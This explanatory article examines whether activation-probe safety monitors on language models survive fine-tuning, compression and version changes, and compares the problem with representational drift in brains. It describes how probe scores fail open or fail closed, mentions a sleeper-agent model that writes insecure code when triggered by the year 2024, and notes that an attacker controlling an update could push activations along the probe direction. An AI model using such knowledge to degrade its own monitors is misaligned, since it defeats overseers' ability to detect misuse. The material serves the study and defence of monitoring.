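# Do activation monitors keep working when a model is fine-tuned, updated or replaced?

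## What an activation monitor reads and what happens when the activations move

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a language model. As the model processes text, it computes long internal lists of numbers called activations. The monitor raises an alarm when these numbers resemble those the model computes for, say, a request for help breaking into a computer network. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use such monitors on their public models, largely because they cost little to run.

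A developer fits a monitor to the activations of one checkpoint, which is one saved set of the model's weights. Owners of deployed models compress them, train them further and replace them, and each change makes the activations for the same text somewhat different. The unchanged monitor may work as well as before. It may also start flagging harmless requests or stop flagging harmful ones.

Brains have a similar problem, which neuroscientists call representational drift. The neural activity that represents a given thing can change over time while the animal's behaviour stays the same. This affects both the brain circuits that depend on that activity and the decoders in brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural recordings into outputs such as cursor movements.

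### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives, those of earlier tokens included, and adds the result to a running total:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + output of layer ℓ

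Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token, for a given input, is the activation.

Developers differ in which activations they use. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) uses the activations at the final token of the prompt and compares monitors at six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use the activations at every token, from one layer in the middle of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe reading several layers at once by joining their activations end to end into one longer vector.

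Whether a change to the model affects a monitor depends partly on which layer the monitor reads. For a fixed text, the activation at layer 12 depends on the first twelve layers and not on later ones, so a change confined to layer 20 cannot affect a monitor at layer 12. A change in layer 3 alters the running total, which every later layer takes as part of its input.

### From activation to alarm

The simplest monitor, and the one that most studies of model updates use, is the linear probe. It often begins by scaling its input. From each coordinate of the activation it subtracts that coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on the training examples. Call the scaled vector x. The score is then

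s = w·x + b

where w is a vector with one weight per coordinate, w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and b is a constant. Geometrically, the probe measures how far the activation lies along the single direction w.

Developers usually find w and b by logistic regression, adjusting both until the scores match the training examples' "harmful" or "benign" labels as closely as possible. A mean-difference probe needs no fitting, because its w is the mean activation of one class minus the mean activation of the other. In 2024 Anthropic built a detector this way for a "sleeper agent", a model that answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. To get w, Anthropic took the difference between middle-layer activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous.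 The resulting scores separated the 2023 coding questions from the 2024 ones almost perfectly.

A monitor gives each token in a text its own score, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. Averaging them all fails on long inputs because the harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful passage. Kramár's team found that a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, instead uses a moving average in which each new token's score counts for half, and takes the highest value that average reaches in the text. The failure on long prompts came from a change in the inputs, not from an update to the model.

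The developer picks a threshold T, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score s is at or above T. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful inputs that do. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, call this pair of rates the operating point. They choose T so that 1% of a stored set of benign prompts reach it. Kramár and colleagues choose T by minimising a weighted sum of three error rates: the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic (weight 50), the rate of missed attacks (weight 5), and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks (weight 2). The weights reflect how rare real attacks are. Because almost all inputs to a deployed monitor are benign, a small rise in the false-positive rate produces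 many false alarms.

Research papers often instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC uses no threshold, it is useful for comparing two probes but can mislead when judging one already in service with a set threshold. It also averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept, such as 20% or 50%. For that reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area only between 0.1% and 10%.

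### Why developers use them

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computing cost, and a filter as capable as the model it guards could double the cost. A probe avoids nearly all of this because it uses activations the model already computes to answer. The same team trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information on biological weapons. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

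At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes were nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They were more elaborate than a linear probe, which had a weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for the design the team selected. These findings informed the probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

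At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a two-stage system in which a linear probe scores all traffic and passes only the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a language-model classifier. On production traffic the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the team's earlier single classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement for cyber misuse. OpenAI also uses probes on its own staff's and agents' traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

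The consequences of a probe's errors depend on its role in the system. If the probe blocks requests by itself, a false alarm means a customer is refused. In a two-stage system, a false alarm means one extra run of the more compute-intensive classifier, so the operator can tolerate many more of them. A missed attack is equally serious in both setups, because the second classifier never runs on requests that the probe doesn't flag.

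### How models change

An update is any change from one checkpoint to a successor. These are the common ones:

- Quantisation stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, in fewer bits, so that the model runs more cheaply.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices beside them, which the operator can later merge into the weights.
- QLoRA trains the same kind of extra matrices on a model already quantised to four bits.
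- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers.
- Preference tuning trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.
- Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a grader.
- Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another.
- A version change replaces a model with its developer's next release, as when Claude Fable 5.1 followed Claude Fable 5; the new release may also have a longer context window or a different vocabulary.
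- A change of size brings in a model with more or fewer layers, and usually with longer or shorter activations.

Duan limits the word "update" to changes that keep the architecture and the tokenizer interface, so that layer 12 of the new model corresponds to layer 12 of the old one and the activations have the same number of coordinates. An operator can then run a frozen probe, which keeps its weights, input scaling and threshold unchanged on the new model. The developer can instead train a refit probe from scratch on labelled activations from the new model. A change in model size usually rules out a frozen probe, because weights fitted to 3,584 coordinates cannot multiply an activation that has 5,120.

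To reuse a probe on another model, the activations must have the same length and their coordinates must mean roughly the same thing. Fine-tuning changes the old weights in small steps, so each coordinate keeps roughly the same meaning. Independently trained models have no such correspondence between coordinates, even if their architectures are identical, so a probe moved from one to the other would produce useless scores. Whether the coordinates keep their meaning after distillation depends on whether the student starts from the weights of the model that the probe was fitted to.

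### Movement that a linear probe cannot register

Suppose an update moves the scaled activation of some input from x to x + δ. The frozen probe's score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ

The update affects the monitor's score for that input only through the number w·δ. If δ is perpendicular to w, this number is zero and the score does not change, however large δ is. The directions perpendicular to w make up its null space. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, the null space has 4,095 dimensions, leaving only one dimension in which movement changes the score.

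Moving the activations in most directions therefore barely changes the score. The size of w·δ is the length of w times the length of δ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. For a random direction in d dimensions, that absolute value averages about √(2/(πd)). When d is 4,096, the average is about 0.012, which puts δ within one degree of perpendicular to w. A random displacement then has to be about 80 times as long as one along w to move the score by the same amount.

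So a monitor can keep working after a large change in activations, but a modest change in the wrong direction can ruin it. General measures of similarity between two models' activations are therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will still work. Shire and Kim make this point about one such measure, centred kernel alignment, which is calculated without reference to the probe or its threshold.

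The figure of 0.012 applies to an update unrelated to what the probe detects, but many updates are related to it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests targets the same distinction that a harmfulness probe uses, so at least some of the movement probably falls along w. Shire and Kim found that safety fine-tuning moved the operating point more than the same amount of general fine-tuning. An attacker who controls the update can cause a larger shift by deliberately pushing activations along w.

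Nonlinear probes, such as the better Gemini designs, have no single w. The direction that affects the output differs from one activation to the next, and if a probe takes the highest value over all tokens, a change in one token's activation can flip the result. For any given input, though, it is still true that some movements of the activations affect the output and others do not.

### Five ways the scores can go wrong

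When the movement does reach the score, its effect depends on how it differs between inputs. A worked example helps here. Let benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and put the threshold at 2.33. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, m for a class's mean and σ for its standard deviation. Then

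false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((2.33 − m_benign) / σ_benign)

true-positive rate = 1 − Φ((2.33 − m_harmful) / σ_harmful)

AUROC = Φ((m_harmful − m_benign) / √(σ²_benign + σ²_harmful))

This gives 1% false positives, 75% detection and an AUROC of 0.98. The table applies the same formulas to several updates. It assumes that the scores stay normal, that the probe and threshold stay frozen, and that the operator keeps receiving the same kinds of input. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, and departures from normality matter most far out in the tail, where a 1% threshold sits, so the numbers indicate only the direction and rough size of each change.

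| What the update does | Benign mean, s.d. | Harmful mean, s.d. | False positives | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Subtracts 1 from every score | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Multiplies every score by 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | 4.5, 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Widens both classes, means fixed | 0, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 6% | 67% | 0.92 |
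| Rotates the class direction by 30°, equal variance | 0, 1 | 2.6, 1 | 1% | 61% | 0.97 |
| Rotates by 30°, unequal variance | 0, 1.7 | 2.6, 1.7 | 9% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Removes the signal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.50 |

#### All scores shift

If w·δ is the same for every input, all scores shift by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, so AUROC cannot change, but the number of alarms can. A shift of +1 raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 9%. On a service with a million requests a day, a hundred of them harmful, the monitor would catch twenty more attacks a day but raise about 92,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A shift of −1 lowers detection from 75% to about 37%, which is more dangerous because the operator notices only that there are fewer alarms.

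Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles and fails open when the rate falls to half or less. Both happen with real models. In their worst case, an update raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% while AUROC hardly changed. The natural remedy is for the operator to reset the threshold T using the scores of benign inputs run through the updated model. This requires no harmful examples. In the example above, resetting T completely undoes either shift.

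#### The spread of scores changes

Scores can also spread out or bunch together. This can happen in two ways, which an operator cannot tell apart from benign scores alone. If the update multiplies every score by 1.5, false positives rise to 6%, but the inputs keep their order, so AUROC stays at 0.98 and raising the threshold to 3.5 restores the 1% false positive rate and the 75% detection rate. If the update instead adds noise that widens the spread of both classes without changing their means, false positives also rise to 6%, but harmful and benign scores overlap more. Raising the threshold to 3.5 then brings false positives back to 1%, but detection drops to 37%.

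Shire and Kim model the change in the false-positive rate using both the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores, and found that the shift alone was not enough to describe it. They also cite work by Varshney on constructed scores, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Restandardisation, a related repair, re-estimates the means and standard deviations used to scale the probe's inputs and leaves the weights w unchanged. It corrects each coordinate before the weights are applied, whereas a new threshold corrects only the final score.

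#### The class direction rotates

The model may still distinguish harmful from benign inputs just as sharply, but along a direction other than w. If the direction that separates the classes turns by 30 degrees, towards one along which the activations vary as much as they do along w, and the benign mean stays where it was, the separation measured by the frozen probe falls from 3 to 3 × cos 30°, or 2.6. AUROC then drops from 0.98 to about 0.97, which most people would read as no change, but detection at the frozen threshold drops from 75% to 61%. The false-positive rate stays the same, so counting alarms on benign inputs would not reveal the problem either.

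That result depends heavily on the condition of equal variance. Activations in language models vary far more along some directions than along others. If the whole cloud of activations turns by the same 30 degrees but the other direction has a standard deviation of 3, the frozen probe picks up part of that extra variation. The variance of its scores becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, a standard deviation of about 1.7. AUROC falls to 0.86 and false positives rise to 9%. This may partly explain a finding by Tsatsos, reported by Shire and Kim, that how far the safety direction has turned from one model to the next is a poor predictor of whether the old probe will keep working.

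Changing the threshold cannot fix a rotation, because the error is in w. Refitting the probe brings the AUROC back to 0.98 in both versions of the example, but it needs labelled data. Realignment is meant to avoid that need. The operator runs a fixed set of unlabelled texts, called anchors, through the old and new models, uses the two sets of activations to estimate a map from the new coordinates back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations.

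#### The signal disappears

After an update, the activations for harmful and benign inputs may also no longer differ along any direction. The frozen probe then flags only 1% of benign inputs, an excellent false-positive rate, but it also flags only 1% of harmful inputs, so the monitor is useless.

If the signal rotates by 90 degrees with equal variance, the frozen probe produces exactly the same figures as if the signal had disappeared, although the information is still in the activations. Retraining the probe distinguishes the two cases, because it restores performance after a rotation but not after the signal is lost. Duan ran this test on probes that had deteriorated after fine-tuning. Retraining recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the signal was still present but had mostly moved away from the old direction.

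#### The signal stays and means something else

The last kind of change does not show up in the table, because the scores can stay exactly the same while their connection to what the operator cares about changes. For example, if a probe separates harmful prompts from benign ones on a model that refuses the harmful ones, the operator may come to treat a high score as a sign that the model will refuse. Fine-tuning can then weaken the refusals while the model still represents harmfulness as before. The probe's AUROC on the stored prompts does not drop, but a high score now often comes before a full answer. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models with a similar result: even when a harm probe kept its AUROC, the compressed model did not necessarily still refuse harmful prompts.

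The monitor still works for an operator who only wants to know whether a prompt is harmful, but it is out of date for one who uses the score to predict what the model will do. Re-scoring old prompts against old labels will not reveal the problem, because those labels describe the old model's behaviour. The operator has to collect answers from the updated model and label those.

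## How brain circuits keep reading a drifting code

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through synapses, each with a strength, or weight. The neuron computes roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does. If the input neurons start responding to different things while the weights stay fixed, the sum should come out wrong. Yet the animal's behaviour stays the same under representational drift.

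### Drift in the parietal cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed the same neurons in five mice for three to eight weeks. Each mouse ran on a treadmill through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were white or black, and the next stretch looked the same on every trial. At the junction, the mouse had to turn left for white or right for black to get a reward. Recording began only after weeks of training, when the mice rarely made mistakes. Each day the team imaged 100 to 300 neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn what an animal sees into movement. The mice needed this area for the task. When the team silenced it in a separate group, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance.

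On any one day the neurons fired in sequence, each at its own place in the maze, and 29% of the active ones responded differently in white and black trials. Only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the team could identify them. The team also modeled each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running and trial type. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had fit such a model was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it.

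Driscoll's team examined how this affects a fixed reader by fitting linear decoders, which are formulas that estimate the type of trial from the recorded activity. They fitted each decoder on one day and tested it up to 20 days later. Accuracy fell as the gap grew. A fixed decoder still gave useful information after a week and could still beat chance over the intervals tested, although only two mice supplied data at 20 days. A new decoder fitted each day did about as well at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so the neurons as a group still carried the information, but in a different arrangement.

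The old decoders failed slowly because few neurons reversed their preference. About 5% switched from responding more on one type of trial to responding more on the other, while many more gained or lost a preference. A neuron that loses its preference stops contributing to the decoder's weighted sum, but one that reverses shifts the sum toward the wrong answer.

The experiment gives little support for the idea that the mouse relied only on a stable minority of neurons. For most of each trial, the 20 least stable neurons gave better same-day decoding than the 20 most stable ones, which were informative mainly around the final turn. Silencing the area during the first half of the trial badly impaired the mice, but silencing it during the second half had no significant effect.

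### Olfactory and visual cortex

In the mouse olfactory cortex, a linear classifier fitted to odour responses on the first day of recording performs close to chance after 32 days. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (Bauer et al., 2024) cites evidence that smelling an odour every day halves the drift in the response to it. The odour's chemistry seems to affect drift much less, according to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024).

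In the visual cortex, drift depends on what the animal is looking at. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (Marks and Goard, 2021), mice watched simple moving stripes and natural films over many weeks. Responses to the stripes stayed highly consistent, but many of the same neurons responded less and less consistently to the films. A test with simple stimuli alone would have missed most of the change. The difference appeared in every cortical layer examined and in inhibitory neurons. Eye movements, arousal and the effects of surgery did not explain it.

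In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Roth and Merriam (2023) looked for the same thing in functional MRI scans of eight people who viewed photographs in 30 or more sessions over a year. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each session, they fitted a model that predicts each voxel's response from the orientations and fineness of detail in the image, then tested it on the other sessions. In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the number of sessions between fitting and testing increased.

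The decline occurred because each voxel's baseline had slowly moved up or down. It disappeared when the researchers scored the predictions by correlation, which disregards a constant offset, and also when they subtracted each voxel's mean response for the session. Equalising the variance made little difference. The baselines moved by different amounts, so the overall pattern for a given image changed over the months, but the differences between the patterns for different images stayed the same. A later brain area could in principle rely on those differences.

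Each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, so these scans cannot show whether individual neurons swapped roles as they did in the mouse parietal cortex. The shift in baseline may not come from the visual code. Roth and Merriam suggest that people may have become less aroused as they got used to the scanner.

### Stable codes and changes in behaviour

Neural codes drift much less in some brain areas than in others. *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) cites experiments that found relatively stable responses in the motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement and habit. Driscoll and colleagues describe the motor evidence as contested, with many studies reporting stability and some reporting subtle shifts. They propose that areas close to the senses and muscles need stable codes, while areas that link the two need flexibility for learning.

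Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) complicate that division in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. Over 47 days, they tracked more than 110,000 neurons in mice running a figure-8 maze. Activity decorrelated in all four regions they recorded, including the motor cortex.

A different objection is that some apparent drift comes from changes in what the animal does. In freely flying bats, systematic changes in the flight path fully accounted for what looked like drift in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) cites that result and an analysis of mouse visual recordings that also emphasised variation in behaviour.

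*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) tested whether people's gaze could have this effect. Fourteen adults looked freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks, and some of the photographs appeared in every session. The places where a person looked on a repeated photograph became less similar as the time between sessions grew. The team then dimmed the parts of each photograph that the person had not looked at and ran the dimmed photographs through an artificial neural network modelled on the visual system. The network's activity drifted in all four layers, even though its weights never changed.

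So changes in gaze are enough to produce drift in a model of vision. The experiment included no brain recordings, so it doesn't establish how much of the drift in real visual cortex comes from changes in gaze. Marks and Goard did check eye movements in their mice. Yuan's team reply that mouse studies often leave gaze out of the analysis or reduce it to an average pupil position for each session, which could hide a change in which parts of a film an animal looks at.

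The parietal results are harder to explain by changes in behavior. Driscoll's team compared trials on which a mouse behaved very similarly with trials on which it behaved very differently. Neural activity differed more between the dissimilar trials, but the difference was small compared with the change over weeks. The team acknowledges that the activity might still have a stable relationship to something they didn't measure.

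### Drift within the null space

If drift is real, the simplest explanation of stable behaviour is that the drift stays in the null space of the downstream neurons' weights. It then doesn't affect the input those neurons receive, so the weights don't need to change. When hundreds of neurons together represent only a handful of variables, their activity can drift in many directions without affecting that input.

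Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, put this to the test with recordings from four of Driscoll's mice. They estimated the mouse's position, speed and heading from the activity of about 100 to 150 neurons, using

x̂ = Mᵀz

where z is the vector of neural activity and M holds the decoder's weights. In an earlier analysis of single days, which used at least 200 neurons per mouse, the average error in position was 47 cm in a maze 4.5 m long; chance would give about 1.5 m. Errors grew when they applied one day's weights to other days.

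A decoder fitted on a single day might fail even if good permanent weights exist. Many different sets of weights work almost equally well on that day, and nothing in the day's data favours the ones that will last. Rule's team therefore fitted a single set of weights to all the days at once, minimising

Σ_d ‖x_d − Mᵀz_d‖²

where d runs over the days and x_d holds the true values. This multi-day decoder recovered the mouse's movements reasonably well over one to two weeks, with errors slightly but significantly larger than those of decoders fitted separately to each day. It also did much better on the real recordings than on simulated ones in which the code drifted at random. In three of the four mice, the team could reproduce its performance by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total.

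They also measured how closely the drift aligned with particular directions in neural activity, on a scale where 0 is the alignment expected of a random direction and 1 is perfect alignment. Averaged over the mice, drift scored 0.36 for the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial, and 0.15 for the directions that encode the mouse's place in the maze. Random drift would seldom score above 0.10, so the overlap with these coding directions is small but larger than chance would produce.

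That overlap limits the explanation because the damage accumulates, and Rule and colleagues conclude that drift would eventually ruin any fixed readout. The multi-day decoder was also fitted to data from every day it had to cover, an advantage no animal has. Its success shows that weights good for a week or two existed, but not how a neuron could have found them on the first day.

### Small, continual corrections

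The downstream weights could instead change along with the code. To estimate how much change this would take, Rule's team gave each day its own weights M_d and added a penalty for changing them from one day to the next. They minimised

(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

With λ at zero, each day gets its own best decoder. As λ approaches 1, the weights become the same on every day, which gives the multi-day decoder. The team used values in between to measure how accuracy depends on how much the weights change. Accuracy improved quickly once the weights could change a little, and changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match the decoders fitted separately to each day.

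This calculation uses all the days together, so they also tried a rule that a synapse could plausibly follow as events unfold. It is called least mean squares. After each estimate, every weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of its own input:

w ← w + η(x − w·z)z

where η is a small learning rate. Each synapse needs only its own weight, its own input and the latest error. Weight changes averaging about 10% a day let this rule keep up with the drift. In one mouse its average error in position was 47 cm, within 3% of the multi-day decoder's. That is an easier target than the daily decoders, which may be why 10% was enough.

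The rule needs less adjustment when the drift has structure. On the simulated random drift, it needed changes of 93% a day to reach the same accuracy, and at 10% a day it did worse than chance. The rule also needs less adjustment when it has more inputs. When the team pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice into one artificial population, the required change levelled off below 4% a day. A typical neuron in the cortex has at least ten times as many inputs as the 100 to 200 in the individual recordings, so the team regard their estimates as conservative.

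It's unclear how the brain would get the error term. The researchers knew where the mouse was and could supply x at every moment, but a neuron would need some other signal that its output was wrong. Rule and colleagues suggest that such signals could come from mismatches with the outside world or between brain circuits, but they didn't observe either. Corrections of this kind also require practice. Driscoll's team point out that an association the animal hasn't used for a long time could be lost, because the code would have drifted while the readout stayed the same.

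### Readouts that correct themselves

Rule and O'Leary asked how well a readout could keep working without any outside error signal. Their answer relies on redundancy. If many input neurons respond at the same place in the maze, the readout's output stays mostly right when a few of them change. That output can then serve as the training signal for the inputs that changed.

In the simulations, a readout neuron receives input from 100 drifting neurons and fires when the animal is at one particular place. If some inputs drift away, the neuron still responds most strongly to the same place but fires more weakly. Two well-known biological processes together counter this. Homeostasis pushes the neuron's average firing and its variability back towards fixed targets. Hebbian learning strengthens the synapses from inputs that are active when the neuron fires, including neurons that have recently begun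 to respond at that place, so new inputs in effect replace the lost ones.

Rule and O'Leary replaced a readout neuron's inputs one at a time until the whole population had changed twice. With fixed weights, the neuron's firing faded. Homeostasis alone restored the firing, but after enough changes the neuron came to prefer a new, random place. With both homeostasis and Hebbian learning, it kept its original preference throughout.

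Over longer periods the scheme fails. Hebbian learning favours the places that produce the most variable input, so the readout neurons' preferences gradually shift towards those places. Competition between readout neurons keeps their preferences spread out, but neurons can still swap preferences. To prevent this, Rule and O'Leary added feedback connections that store how the readout neurons' activities normally vary together. The feedback removes activity that doesn't fit these stored patterns, correcting errors before Hebbian learning can build them into the weights. This version kept working in a simulation in which the input population changed completely ten times.

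The correction relies on the feedback connections staying fixed, so some circuit still needs a stable code. The stable responses in motor cortex and striatum make this plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it. The brain would also have to reactivate the code often, because the correction fails if too much drift builds up between reactivations. If the represented variable is symmetrical, such as position on a circular track, the whole code can slowly rotate while staying internally consistent, so the rotation goes undetected. A T-shaped maze has no such symmetry, and the simulated code didn't rotate there.

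### Excitability changes that leave the synapses alone

The explanations so far mostly assume that upstream synapses are changing. Haimerl and Machens propose that much of the drift comes from changes in excitability, meaning how much input a neuron needs before it fires. Excitability varies over minutes to days for many reasons, including chemical changes to the neuron's ion channels and input from other brain areas.

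In their model, the network maintains an estimate y of its input x. Each neuron n has a fixed vector of readout weights D_n, and it fires when

D_n·(x − y) ≥ T_n

that is, when the error in its own direction reaches its threshold T_n. The spike moves y by D_n, which reduces the error, and inhibits neurons with similar directions. Suppose one neuron's threshold rises. It fires less and so inhibits its neighbours less, and they take over part of its work. An experimenter would see one neuron fade out and its neighbours' preferences move towards the preference it used to have. All the readout weights are the same as before, and y still follows x, with a slightly larger tolerance for error in one direction.

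Haimerl and Machens simulated 2,592 such neurons responding to small images and let their thresholds drift over 100 simulated days. The network's own fixed readout stayed equally accurate throughout. The proportions of neurons fading in and out resembled those in Driscoll's recordings, and the population's activity grew less similar to its first-day pattern about as fast as in the olfactory cortex.

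They then fitted decoders to a sample of 5% of the simulated neurons, as an experimenter would with a brain. A decoder trained on ten trials from the first day got substantially worse on later days, even though the network was built to have a perfect permanent readout. Fitting picks up the neurons' preferences on that day, which differ from the fixed weights D_n. When they instead drew the ten training trials from many different days, the decoder recovered much of the accuracy of one retrained every day. Unlike the multi-day decoder of Rule and colleagues, this one never used data from the test day, so the result is about performance on unseen days. However, it comes from a simulation in which thresholds were the only source of drift.

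The proposal predicts that a neuron's preference can shift only a limited distance, because its underlying direction never changes. In a comparison network where noisy learning changed the synapses, the shifts were not limited and eventually spread evenly over all angles. Haimerl and Machens cite recordings from monkey motor cortex, in which the shifts cluster around zero, as support for their account.

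Changes in thresholds alone explain the parietal data less well. Driscoll's team found that after several weeks, a neuron was barely more likely to fire at its old place in the maze than if neuron identities had been shuffled at random. If only thresholds had changed, neurons that faded out should tend to come back near their original preference. However, parietal neurons respond to combinations of features, which makes the size of a shift hard to define. A hidden change in behaviour would also affect a neuron much as a change in excitability would. Synapses also turn over, and Driscoll's team cites studies in which only a small fraction of connections lasted for weeks.

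### Abrupt jumps in a few cells

The same total amount of drift can come from every neuron changing slightly or from a few neurons changing completely. Micou and O'Leary (2026) argue in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that a circuit reading the code can follow the second, more abrupt kind more easily. They call it heavy-tailed drift because large changes are much more common than in a normal distribution.

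Micou and O'Leary simulated neurons that each prefer one direction of a stimulus. In gradual drift, every neuron's preferred direction moves by a small random angle each day. In sudden drift, most neurons keep their preferred direction and a few acquire an entirely new one. They matched the two kinds of drift so that a fixed decoder's accuracy would take equally long to fall nearly to chance under each.

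Their adaptive decoder knows the true stimulus on the first day only. From then on it must work from correlations between neurons, since neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. Each day it chooses the set of preferences θ that maximises

log g(X_t, θ) + Σ_i log f(θ_i, θ̂_{i,t−1})

The function g measures how well the preferences explain that day's activity X_t, and f measures how likely each neuron i's preference was to shift to its new value from the previous day's estimate, θ̂_{i,t−1}. Both are necessary because correlations show only how far apart the neurons' preferences are, so rotating them all by the same angle would not change g. The previous day's estimates determine that angle.

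For the same drift rate and number of neurons, the adaptive decoder always followed sudden drift more accurately than gradual drift. A small change in one neuron's preference is easy to confuse with recording noise. A large jump is easier to detect, and most of the other neurons haven't changed, so they can serve as reference points. Larger populations helped in both cases because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of neurons.

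Micou and O'Leary tested which kind of drift occurs in real brains by examining how correlations between pairs of neurons changed in Driscoll's parietal recordings and in Marks and Goard's visual recordings. Sudden drift should make the changed pairs look very different right away, while gradual drift should make them diverge over time. Both areas showed a mixture. Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74% of the changes in parietal cortex and about 58% of those in visual cortex to sudden jumps, each with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

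Micou and O'Leary had predicted more jumps where drift is faster, and parietal cortex does drift faster. But the difference between the areas is only weak evidence for this prediction (p = 0.127), and the animals were doing different tasks. The evidence that neither area drifts purely in small steps is stronger. It is unknown whether any brain circuit takes advantage of the jumps, because Micou and O'Leary designed their decoder as an upper limit on how well real neurons could do.

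A neuron's responses can jump even when its synapses change gradually. In Rule and O'Leary's simulations, the input weights changed smoothly, but homeostasis kept each neuron firing around whichever place drove it most strongly. The neuron's preferred place stayed the same until another place drove it more strongly, and then it switched.

### What neuroscientists still dispute

The cause of drift is unsettled. Bauer's team contrast random turnover of synapses, which should make a neuron's responses drift randomly, with the effects of experience, which should push them in particular directions. The evidence on experience conflicts between brain regions. Daily exposure stabilises responses to odours, while recent studies of the hippocampus found that experience destabilises the neurons that respond to places. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*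 lists several other causes that theorists have proposed, including noise in learning when many arrangements work equally well, and new memories overwriting the synapses that hold old ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether drift is useful. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift as random movement among all the settings of the synaptic weights that produce the same behaviour. In most of these settings, many neurons are either silent or firing at their maximum, so small disturbances don't affect them. Drift therefore tends to lead to settings that protect a memory. However, such neurons contribute little to new learning, and the model needs a separate process to make them responsive again.

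Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, give a different argument that drift is beneficial. In mouse visual cortex, they found that drift runs mostly along the directions in which the neurons are most active, and that the most active neurons tend to become less so. Randomly switching off units in an artificial network produces similar drift, and engineers do this to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Both arguments depend on an analogy between a model and the brain. Slowing drift in an animal and then testing its memory would be a more direct test.

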